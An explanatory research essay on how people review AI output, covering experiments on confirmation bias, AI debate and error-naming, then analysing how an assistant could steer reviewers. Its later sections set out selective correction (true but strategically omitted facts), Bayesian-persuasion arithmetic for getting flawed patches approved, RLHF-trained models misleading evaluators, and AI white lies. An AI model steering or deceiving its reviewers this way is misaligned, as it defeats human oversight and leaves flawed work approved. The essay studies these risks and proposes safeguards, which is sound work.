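In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of help on one task. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked people recruited online to judge whether each was accurate. An AI system judged the same sentences by splitting each into separate claims, searching the web, quoting evidence, reasoning about each claim and giving a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict as its confidence.

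The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the average participant 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of participants was right 71.3% of the time. Using participants' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could still help people with the sentences it found hard. They recruited from the same pool of people, divided the participants into ten groups with an average of 72 people in each, and spread those who had taken part before evenly across the groups. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Participants judged 611 sentences on which the AI had low or moderate confidence, and the main analysis covers the 280 hardest. These are some of the results, compared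 with the group that had no help:

| What participants saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
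| Arguments for both verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Only the search results with quoted evidence significantly improved accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, participants scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but lowered it enough when the AI was wrong to cancel out the gain.

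The researchers measured under-reliance by how often people were wrong when the AI was right. They measured over-reliance by whether people did worse with help than without it on the sentences the AI got wrong. Both measures are based only on the AI's final verdict. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may find a useful source but draw the wrong conclusion from it, so a person who relies on the source is not necessarily relying too much on the AI.

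Diagnostic assistants could mislead reviewers in the same way, because a correction usually contains reasoning and a conclusion, the parts that misled people in these experiments. If an assistant explains what a timeout means and adds that the patch can charge twice, the reviewer may accept this without checking it. It would be safer for the assistant to use its diagnosis to choose which evidence to show. For the payment reviewer, it could show a log from a simulation in which the reply gets lost and two charges appear. The reviewer would still have to work out what the log means for the patch, and some would fail to.

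The figures also show why an assistant shouldn't treat every disagreement as a misunderstanding. On the 280 hard sentences, the AI was right and an unassisted person wrong in roughly 17% of judgements, while the person was right and the AI wrong in roughly 24%. An assistant that diagnosed a misconception whenever it disagreed with someone would have been wrong more than half the time. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so it could have avoided many of these mistakes by offering a diagnosis only when it was confident.

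In a later round, when the participants had more practice, evidence no longer helped them with the hard sentences, and seeing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice is the most likely explanation for this rise, though some of it may have come from changes in who took part.

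Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that use findings from education research to teach reviewers. One way to do this would be to diagnose what each reviewer misunderstands. Their results also mean that researchers should compare diagnosis with practice, which may correct some misunderstandings without an assistant. An assistant would also have to keep updating its model of each reviewer, because a reviewer who needed a correction may know more than the assistant a few months later.

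### Research that confirms the AI's answer

Reviewers usually see a model's answer before checking it, and *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects them. It starts with the earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot answered questions better than either the people or the chatbot could alone. On factual questions, however, those people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many of them gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

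For their first experiment, the researchers chose questions that most people could not answer, about medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, then answered again. The participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked it directly, it got three of each participant's four questions right. Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both options.

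Participants were right 55% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. It did seem to help on the questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The researchers read 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model simply switched to arguing for the right answer. Mistakes would be much harder to catch if the model made them consistently.

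The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and half also got a list of AI-written questions to look into. The group with the list scored 73%, and the group without it scored 74%. Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers and also scored 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

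After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what you already believe. They suggest people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even one with little bearing on whether its conclusion was right.

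One of their examples shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differed in only one word, but the list also suggested checking the opening words, which were identical. Confirming that those words are correct may make the AI seem more reliable, but it can't show which translation is better. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert, so the experiment mostly shows that mediocre suggestions don't work. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results are only weak evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

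An assistant that knew what the reviewer believed could suggest a more useful check. The payment reviewer needs to check the case of the lost reply, but could instead spend 20 minutes on the retry loop and become more confident in a faulty patch. These experiments also suggest that an assistant should ask reviewers what they expect before giving its own opinion, since reviewers who hear that opinion first may spend the rest of their time confirming it.

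### Debate and the beliefs people start with

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing diagnosis, because its participants stated their beliefs before seeing any arguments.

The researchers chose ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a more specific question that depended on the general one. In this example, they had to say whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and concluded that such flights were not viable. People who think supersonic aircraft never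 existed are more likely to choose the second answer, which is wrong.

Participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Another group questioned a single AI advocate, which argued for one of the answers whether or not it was true. The researchers collected 507 judgements across five experiments, two of which also included group discussions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the three without discussions:

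| | Participants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, those with the wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Debate, those with the right general belief | 47 | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Single advocate | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Debate, then a question on a related matter | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 |

Debate improved accuracy significantly, and most of the gain came from people who started with the wrong general belief. Of these people, 28.9% changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4.4% changed the other way. The groups are too small to estimate how much debate helps each kind of person. The debate group also started well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so part of its gain may reflect an unlucky start.

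The single advocate did not improve people's accuracy, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Reviewers who say they feel surer after talking to an assistant may therefore be no more accurate. The researchers told the advocate which side to take, so the result doesn't show that an honest assistant would fail.

The last row of the table matters most for misconceptions, because a correction has removed a misconception only if it also prevents the other errors that the misconception would cause. After a debate about American policy, a person might pick the right answer because one debater argued better, and still think that supersonic aircraft never existed. To test for this, the researchers asked some participants a related question instead, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The debate gives participants a new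 reason to answer this correctly only if it has changed their general belief. Similarly, a payment reviewer who rejects the patch after a debate may still approve one that resends refunds.

Accuracy on the related questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Final accuracy was almost the same as for people who answered the question they had read about, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But with groups of this size, the true difference between the two groups could be more than 13 percentage points in either direction. Participants also answered different questions before and after the debate, which makes the change harder to interpret. It is still unclear whether debate corrects the underlying belief.

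Many participants may not have started with a misconception. The researchers chose unfamiliar topics, and people's average confidence before the debate was only 58 out of 100. Some were probably guessing, or forming a view because someone had asked. The payment reviewer has years of experience that seem to confirm their belief, so a debate may have less effect on them.

Pooling answers helped, but not enough to overcome a mistake that most of the group shared. When the researchers combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, but only 41.7% of the time in groups where most members had started with the wrong general belief. In a separate experiment, letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

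The debaters in these experiments did not know what each participant believed, so they had to argue against every possible reason for the wrong answer in at most 300 words. A follow-up experiment could tell the debaters what half of the participants believed and keep everything else the same. Any difference in accuracy between the two halves would then show the effect of knowing those beliefs.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's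 claims instead of checking them. People may behave differently, but this is another reason for an assistant to give reviewers something they can check, such as an input on which the code fails.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

Most of these experiments measured only whether people reached the right verdict. A reviewer who rejects the payment patch because they think it retries too many times reaches the right verdict but misses the real problem.

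*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. For many of the flawed answers, experts have described the error or marked where it occurs. Researchers can therefore check whether a reviewer rejects a flawed answer and whether the reviewer names the true flaw.

Recognizing that an answer is flawed and naming the error can be quite different abilities. On one set of science questions, several AI models were about equally good at telling correct answers from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was worse than the others at naming the errors. People find naming errors hard too. One clinician identified the right error in only 34.4% of a set of flawed medical answers.

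The hardest test in the collection uses arguments about whether a short program works. Each argument reaches the right verdict but misdescribes what is wrong with the program. Human experts explained the argument's mistake correctly only 26.4% of the time, and the best AI model did so 40.1% of the time. Experts often disagreed about these cases, so some may not have a single right answer. But the low scores suggest that people find it especially hard to notice bad reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. This would be a problem both when an assistant reads reviewers' explanations and when reviewers read the assistant's explanations.

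### An experiment that would test diagnosis

Education research suggests that a diagnosis may add little to a good general explanation, so an experiment has to compare the two directly. It would also need a group that receives corrections for beliefs they don't hold, because a real assistant will sometimes misjudge the reviewer. Five groups would be enough, and reviewers of the payment patch might see the following:

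| Group | Help for a reviewer who thinks a timeout means no charge |
|---|---|
| No help | Only the patch and its tests |
| Evidence only | The payment service's documentation on requests that time out |
| General explanation | An account of how payment requests and replies travel, including what happens when either gets lost |
| Correction based on a diagnosis | "You seem to assume that no reply means no charge. In fact, the service may have charged the card before its reply was lost." |
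| Correction based on a wrong diagnosis | "You seem to assume that the patch keeps retrying for ever. In fact, it stops after a fixed number of attempts." |

The general explanation should be as long as the corrections and contain the same crucial fact. Otherwise, if one works better, it might only be because it was clearer or more complete. General explanations can easily fail for other reasons, as in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, where plain-English comments on AI-written assertions had no overall benefit.

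The wrong diagnosis should misstate only what the reviewer believes, while all the information it contains about the patch should be true. The experiment then measures the harm from misjudging reviewers rather than from lying to them. This can be done simply by giving each reviewer in that group a correction written for someone with a different false belief. The two correction groups would then read the same set of texts, and only the match between text and reader would differ.

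The experiment could run as follows:

1. **Prepare the cases.** The researchers collect sound and flawed outputs with known errors, and ask a separate group of reviewers what they think each output does. This reveals which false beliefs are common.
2. **Ask everyone the same diagnostic questions.** Answering questions may itself make people think harder. If only the diagnosis group answered them, the questions could produce a benefit that the researchers would credit to the correction.
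3. **Give each group its help.** The researchers assign reviewers to the five groups at random.
4. **Record the verdict and the reason.** Reviewers approve or reject the output, say how confident they are, and describe any flaw they have found.
5. **Test new cases without help.** Some should come immediately and others a few weeks later.

The new cases should depend on the same belief but look different, such as a patch that resends refunds. Some should be correct patches, because a reviewer who has just learned that resending a request can charge a customer twice may start to reject every patch that retries, including those that use an identifier to prevent duplicates. If all the new patches were faulty, this overcorrection would look like success.

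FindTheFlaws would suit a first version of the experiment, but its programming collection only marks each program as right or wrong. It describes specific errors only for the arguments about the programs. Researchers testing code review would have to use those arguments or ask experts to describe the bugs.

The results would also replace the made-up numbers in the earlier calculation of how sure an assistant should be before it corrects one specific belief. The last three groups would show how often reviewers reach the right view after a general explanation, a well-aimed correction or a misdirected one.

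The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of flawed outputs after a general explanation and 64% after a correction based on a diagnosis. If each reviewer judges one flawed output, the researchers would need about 190 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the corrections raised the figure only to 57%, the researchers would need about 800 per group. Asking each reviewer to judge several outputs would reduce these numbers, but less than proportionally, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar.

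### Why average accuracy can mislead

The experiment should report results for sound and flawed outputs separately. The following numbers are made up to show why. A company has 1,000 patches, of which 900 are sound and 100 are flawed, and its reviewers judge them with and without an assistant:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sound patches approved | 720 of 900 (80%) | 828 of 900 (92%) |
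| Flawed patches rejected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Correct verdicts overall | 780 of 1,000 (78.0%) | 868 of 1,000 (86.8%) |
| Flawed patches approved | 40 | 60 |

Average accuracy rises by almost nine percentage points, but the reviewers now approve 60 flawed patches instead of 40. The assistant has made them more willing to approve any patch, sound or flawed, which raises average accuracy because most patches are sound. Approving every patch without review would raise it further, to 90%.

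The average also depends on how many flawed patches the researchers include. If half of the patches were flawed, the same reviewers' average would fall from 70% to 66%, and the assistant would seem to make them worse. Neither average shows that the reviewers have become better at accepting good work but worse at catching bad work.

*EduPanel* (2026) separately reports whether experts could spot errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and whether they changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. The experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They usually kept their own ratings, whether the AI was right or wrong. A reviewer can therefore recognise whether an assistant is right without changing their verdict, so researchers should measure both.

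When a company uses verdicts to train a model, approving a flawed answer is also a worse mistake than rejecting a sound one, because approval reinforces the flaw while rejection only withholds a reward. In the three combinations where criticism helped the AI judges, Elasky and colleagues found that it reduced wrongful approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points and left wrongful rejections about the same. A diagnostic assistant that had this effect on people would be useful even if it barely changed their average accuracy.

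## How diagnosis could steer a reviewer, and what would limit it

To choose a good correction, an assistant has to predict how each of a reviewer's beliefs affects the verdict. It could use the same predictions to get a different verdict, by choosing which beliefs to change and which to leave alone. The result could look like a successful review, in which the reviewer answered some questions, learned something true and changed their mind.

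An assistant can steer people in this way without planning to. If its training rewarded it whenever reviewers approved, it may favour approval, in the sense that it offers corrections that lead to approval more readily than corrections that lead to rejection.

### Wrong verdicts from true statements

Take the safe payment patch from earlier, whose requests carry an identifier (fact K). The payment service forgets identifiers after 24 hours (fact E), which does no harm because the patch stops retrying after 12 hours (fact F). Now suppose that F is false, and the patch keeps retrying until it gets a reply. A retry on the second day could charge the customer again, so this patch is faulty. Its reviewer doesn't know about the identifier and rejects it:

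| Facts the reviewer learns | Could the customer pay twice, in the reviewer's view? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, after any retry | Reject |
| E | Yes, after any retry, because the request seems to have no identifier | Reject |
| K | No | Approve |
| K and E | Yes, if a retry comes after 24 hours | Reject |

An assistant that mentions K and leaves out E gets the faulty patch approved while telling the reviewer only true things. The reviewer started with two false beliefs, that the request has no identifier and that the service would remember an identifier for ever. These errors cancelled out, so the reviewer's verdict was right until the assistant corrected only one of them. This is selective correction, in which an assistant corrects only the misunderstandings whose removal moves the verdict in the direction it favours.

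Selective correction can also make a reviewer reject good work. If the patch does stop after 12 hours, an assistant that mentions K and E but not F will lead the reviewer to reject a safe patch.

A false correction could also lead the reviewer to approve the faulty patch. The assistant might say that the service keeps identifiers forever, even though the documentation it has read gives a limit of 24 hours. It might also say this by honest mistake, having read only an out-of-date page. The statement is the same in both cases, and the reviewer can find that it is false by checking the current documentation. Selective correction contains no false statement to check, so the reviewer would have to ask about a time limit that nobody has mentioned.

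Over many patches, honest errors should cause both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, while steering should cause mostly one or the other. This is only a rough guide, because an honest assistant's errors can also lean one way. For example, documentation tends to describe what a service does in more detail than how it fails, so an honest assistant that relies on it might err mostly towards approval.

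### Lies and omissions in model reconciliation

Chakraborti and colleagues saw early that model reconciliation could be used to deceive. They allowed only explanations that agree with the system's own model, and pointed out that without this rule, the system could produce explanations that are false according to that model.

Sreedharan and colleagues explain that such a system could use the same search, but could make any change to the person's model. It would then have many more possibilities to consider, so they suggest that telling the truth may take less computation. This is somewhat reassuring for planning programs, but probably not for language models, which can write a false sentence as easily as a true one.

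A rule against stating falsehoods would prevent false corrections but not selective ones. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that even a minimal explanation could count as a lie by omission, since it may stay simple by relying on false beliefs the person still holds. Leaving out E was harmless for the safe patch, but it changes the verdict when the patch never stops retrying.

Every explanation leaves something out, so it is useful to apply the earlier test for a sufficient explanation, which is whether the reviewer would reach the same verdict after learning every relevant fact (the set *D*). For the faulty patch, K alone fails this test because adding E reverses the verdict.

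To apply this test, someone has to know what belongs in *D*. If the assistant supplies the list, it can leave E off, and K will then pass. So the list has to come from somewhere else, such as the payment service's documentation or a second assistant.

### Steering a reviewer who knows the assistant's policy

Knowing that an assistant is biased, and allowing for it, doesn't always protect a reviewer. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to carry out and must report the result honestly. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted.

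The same numbers work for reviewing. Suppose that 30% of patches are sound, and a reviewer approves any patch that has at least a 50% chance of being sound. Without an assistant, the reviewer rejects everything. With one that always gives the right answer, they approve 30%. Now suppose the assistant says "fine" about every sound patch and about three in seven of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 patches:

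| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant says "fine" | 300 | 300 |
| Assistant says "faulty" | 0 | 400 |

A patch that the assistant calls fine has a 50% chance of being sound, which is just enough for the reviewer to approve it. The reviewer therefore approves 60% of patches, even though they know that 70% are unsound and know exactly what the assistant does. The advice hasn't made the reviewer more accurate, since they get 700 of 1,000 verdicts right (300 approvals and 400 rejections), as many as if they had rejected everything. "Fine" could equally stand for a selective correction, such as explaining the identifier without mentioning the time limit.

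More generally, let *p* be the share of patches that are sound, *c* the confidence the reviewer needs, and *f* the share of unsound patches that the assistant calls fine. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's confidence after hearing "fine" is:

*p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

If *p* is below *c*, the assistant can raise *f* until this confidence has fallen to *c*. The share of patches that the reviewer approves is then:

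*p* + (1 − *p*)*f* = *p* ÷ *c*

With *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.5, this is 60%. If the reviewer insists on 90% confidence, it falls to about 33%, and the reviewer approves only about 33 unsound patches among the 1,000, down from 300. Asking for more confidence therefore protects the reviewer, although they will also reject more good patches when an honest assistant is unsure.

The assistant also needs a fairly precise estimate of *c*. If it estimates that the reviewer needs 50% confidence and the reviewer needs 60%, the reviewer will reject every patch the assistant calls fine, and approvals will fall from 60% to zero. If the estimate were uncertain, the assistant would have to mislead the reviewer less often to avoid this risk. A detailed reviewer model reduces that uncertainty, so better diagnosis could allow more steering.

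This result assumes that the reviewer updates by Bayes' rule, has no other information about the patch, and agrees with the assistant that 30% of patches are sound. It also assumes that the assistant sticks to its policy and can't hide or change a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this last assumption is reasonable where a law, a contract or a reputation binds people, or where others can check the procedure, as with clinical trials that researchers must register in advance. An AI assistant is a borderline case, because a company can measure how it behaves over thousands of patches but can't be sure it will behave the same way on the next one.

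Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that breaking the commitment can't increase the gain, so 60% approval is the most any assistant could get from this reviewer. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers what happens when a report follows the official rule only some of the time and otherwise contains whatever the sender likes. Suppose the assistant follows its policy for 80% of patches and calls all the others fine. It can still reach 60% approval with a stricter official policy that passes only two in seven unsound patches. But if it ignores its policy more than three-sevenths of the time, "fine" is such weak evidence that the reviewer goes back to rejecting everything.

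Many real reviewers already know something about the patch, which makes them harder to steer than this ideal one. But they may not know that the assistant favours approval, or may trust it too much, and then the 60% limit no longer applies.

### Models trained on people's approval

There is some experimental evidence that training can produce output that misleads reviewers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to produce output that people rate highly. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

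Asking people to rate every output during training would have cost too much, so automatic scores replaced human ratings. For the questions, a second model imitated human judgements, either of similar answers and arguments or of chatbot conversations in general. For the programs, the score depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study showed people mostly wrote simple tests.

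People then judged the models' output from before and after training. For the questions, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes for each answer. For the programs, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes each, and could run the program and write their own tests:

| Task and source of the training score | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
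|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, judgements of chatbots in general | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved more of their work. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

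After training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. Faulty programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first, and could pass every test a student wrote. Similarly, the tests for the original payment patch covered only the case its reviewer had in mind.

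These models had no information about individual reviewers, and training favoured whatever people in general tend to miss. An assistant with a good model of a particular reviewer could in principle exploit what that person misses.

However, the study's training method is in dispute. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code, which they think made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and reran only one of the three experiments, and found no evidence for the original claims. In a longer post with the same title, they describe their evidence as "not comprehensive". According to a reader's comment on a forum version of the critique, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

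Bugs in the training wouldn't change how people responded to the resulting model's answers, so the experiment is still fairly good evidence that people approve more wrong answers when a model has learned to satisfy weak checks. It is much weaker evidence about whether ordinary training has this effect and how large the effect would be.

### Persuasion in both directions

An AI can also mislead people through conversation. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Participants explained why they believed the theory and the model answered those reasons, which is quite close to diagnosing a false belief and correcting it.

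In a 2026 follow-up, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it, and participants rated it more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at raising belief.

That last result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to reviewing. Most conspiracy theories have few true facts in their favor, so a model limited to true statements has little evidence to offer for them. A faulty patch usually has many good features, and one true fact about its identifier can be enough to get it approved.

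In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested advice that was sometimes deliberately misleading. They asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. After a first answer, participants could ask for advice, which the researchers had written in one of eight styles. One false claim was that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles. The misleading advice said that the production company works mainly in Los Angeles and included a question suggesting that it would film there. Another style left out the crucial detail. For the claim that Martin Van Buren was the tenth US president, the advice gave the years of his presidency but omitted that he was the eighth.

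Accuracy rose from 56% to 72% overall. Surprisingly, it also rose modestly with the misleading style, and by about 13 percentage points with the style that distorted or left out information. Some participants noticed that an adviser was trying to confuse them and thought harder about the claim.

Misleading advice could still harm reviewers. Participants found out after every claim whether they were right, so they could learn which advisers to distrust, while a reviewer may not hear about a double charge for months. The study used only five claims for each style. It also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

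Participants became more confident with every style, including those that didn't make them significantly more accurate. The style they liked best distracted them with side issues and produced no significant improvement. A company therefore can't use reviewers' confidence or satisfaction to judge whether an assistant is misleading them.

It is less clear that knowing more about a person makes an AI better at steering them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions each while talking to an AI, such as which of two candidates to hire. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. In one of these, it also received the participant's scores on a personality test and answers about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. The extra information made no significant difference, though the study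 may have been too small to detect one. Earlier research cited in the paper is mixed on whether such information makes an AI more persuasive.

However, a personality score doesn't identify a reviewer's specific misunderstandings, as a diagnosis would. An AI could know that a reviewer is conscientious without knowing that they think payment services remember identifiers forever. None of these experiments gave an AI a list of a person's false beliefs about the decision and measured how much better it became at steering that person.

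### Steering toward the right verdict

If a patch is faulty and an assistant gets the reviewer to reject it by saying something untrue, the customer is better off, so objecting to the falsehood may seem pedantic.

Some people find such lies acceptable. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine a two-member rescue team in a damaged building. In one scenario, rubble in several places has forced one rescuer to take a strange route, and the other asks why. Listing every blockage would take time, so the first falsely says that a certain door is blocked, which would explain the route. In another, one rescuer lies about which areas are clear so that the other will search somewhere more useful.

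Participants were divided over the lie about clear areas, but more accepted the lie about the door. About 60% approved of the door lie when the listener was a robot. When the researchers added that the other team member would find out, support for the lie disappeared unless that team member was a robot. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, imagines a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

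Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare these lies with what doctors tell patients. Doctors once had much more support for withholding bad news than they do now. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a British court found a surgeon at fault for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. On this view, an omission can wrong someone by taking a decision away from them, even if they would have decided the same way.

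A more practical reason for companies not to allow steering toward the truth is that review exists partly to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an assistant judges 90% of patches correctly, an unaided reviewer judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 patches, the assistant is wrong about 100, and the reviewer disagrees with it on 80 of those. The company can find most of the assistant's mistakes by investigating the disagreements.

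If the assistant instead steers every verdict to match its own view, 90% of verdicts will be right, more than the reviewer would get right alone. But there will be no disagreements left to help find the 100 mistakes, and the company would be paying for a human review that only repeats the assistant's opinion. Sreedharan and colleagues raise a related problem. A robot that lies for its team's benefit may have a faulty sensor, and its teammates may be less forgiving of a lie that goes wrong than of an honest mistake.

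Steering a reviewer toward the truth can also leave them with a false reason for a correct verdict. If they reject the patch because the assistant falsely said the company forbids all retries, they will also reject the next patch that retries safely.

Changing a reviewer's mind can still be legitimate. Wachowiak and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on sound arguments, from manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits biases. A correction counts as rational persuasion if it is true, the reviewer can check it, and nothing else the assistant knows would reverse its effect. Disclosing the assistant's policy is a good idea but not enough, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knew how the prosecutor had designed the investigation and still convicted.

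### What each safeguard would leave open

The table lists ways companies could limit steering, with a rough assessment of whether each would help against false corrections, selective corrections and honest errors. The assessments rest mostly on reasoning, because few experiments have tested these measures against an AI that was trying to steer people.

| Safeguard | False correction | Selective correction | Honest error |
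|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant separate from the author model | Partly | Partly | Only if the two have different blind spots |
| Corrections in both directions | No | Partly | No |
| Rival assistants | Partly | Yes, if the rival knows the missing fact | Partly |
| Verdict recorded before help | Reveals a pattern | Reveals a pattern | Reveals a pattern |
| Checkable evidence | Yes, if someone checks | No | Yes, if someone checks |
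| Logs | After the event | After the event | After the event |
| Warnings from a third party | Partly | Unknown | Unknown |

Using a separate assistant removes a conflict of interest, since an author model trained to win approval would be advising people on its own work. Kim and colleagues conceded that agentic interpretability depends on a cooperative model. But a separate assistant can still favour approval if the company trains it on how satisfied reviewers are, because reviewers may prefer an assistant that helps them finish quickly. Rewarding the assistant when the verdict later proves right would be better, but this requires patches whose faults are eventually discovered. Two models from the same company may also share a misconception, in which case using a separate assistant doesn't protect against honest mistakes.

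A company could also require the assistant to look both for false beliefs that made the reviewer too strict and for ones that made them too lenient. For the patch that never stops retrying, the first kind would come from not knowing K and the second from not knowing E. An assistant could meet this requirement by reporting something trivial, such as a badly named variable, so the company should test the assistant on patches with known faults.

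Suppose reviewers of these test patches have 100 false beliefs that favour approval and 100 that favour rejection. An assistant that corrects 45 of those favouring approval and 90 of those favouring rejection is pushing reviewers toward approval. The company should compare these rates, not the number of corrections in each direction, because if most of the reviewers' false beliefs favour approval, most of an honest assistant's corrections should favour rejection. Equal rates would still not show that the corrections were true.

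Having one assistant argue for approving the patch and another for rejecting it addresses selective correction more directly. There are only two verdicts, so a missing fact that would change the verdict must help one side, which then has a reason to mention it. If one assistant explains the identifier, its rival should bring up the 24-hour limit. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more accurate after reading a debate but not after talking to a single advocate. Debate fails when neither assistant knows the crucial fact. It also does less to stop false corrections if the reviewer can't tell which assistant is lying.

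If reviewers record a verdict before the assistant says anything, the company can see what the assistant's help changed. If a reviewer rejects the patch, talks to the assistant about identifiers and then approves it, the company can look at that conversation when a customer complains. Over many patches with known outcomes, it can count how often help turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and whether the wrong verdict was an approval or a rejection. Recording verdicts won't prevent any particular mistake. The assistant also has to wait for the verdict before asking its diagnostic questions, because the study by Zheng and colleagues suggests that a question can steer someone.

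Checkable evidence works well against false statements, whether or not the assistant knows they are false. A reviewer who is told that the service keeps identifiers forever can look it up. Quoted evidence was the most useful kind of help in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. But *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced, and that companies tend to skip this costly step when they collect people's preferences for training. A company could have a program confirm that every quotation appears in its source.

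Genuine evidence can still be selective. A simulation in which the patch retries after an hour will correctly show a single charge, but it won't test what happens on the second day. The reviewer should therefore choose some of the cases. That isn't enough, because the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues chose their own tests, and faulty programs could still pass them all. An independent list of difficult cases would help if the company keeps it out of the author model's training.

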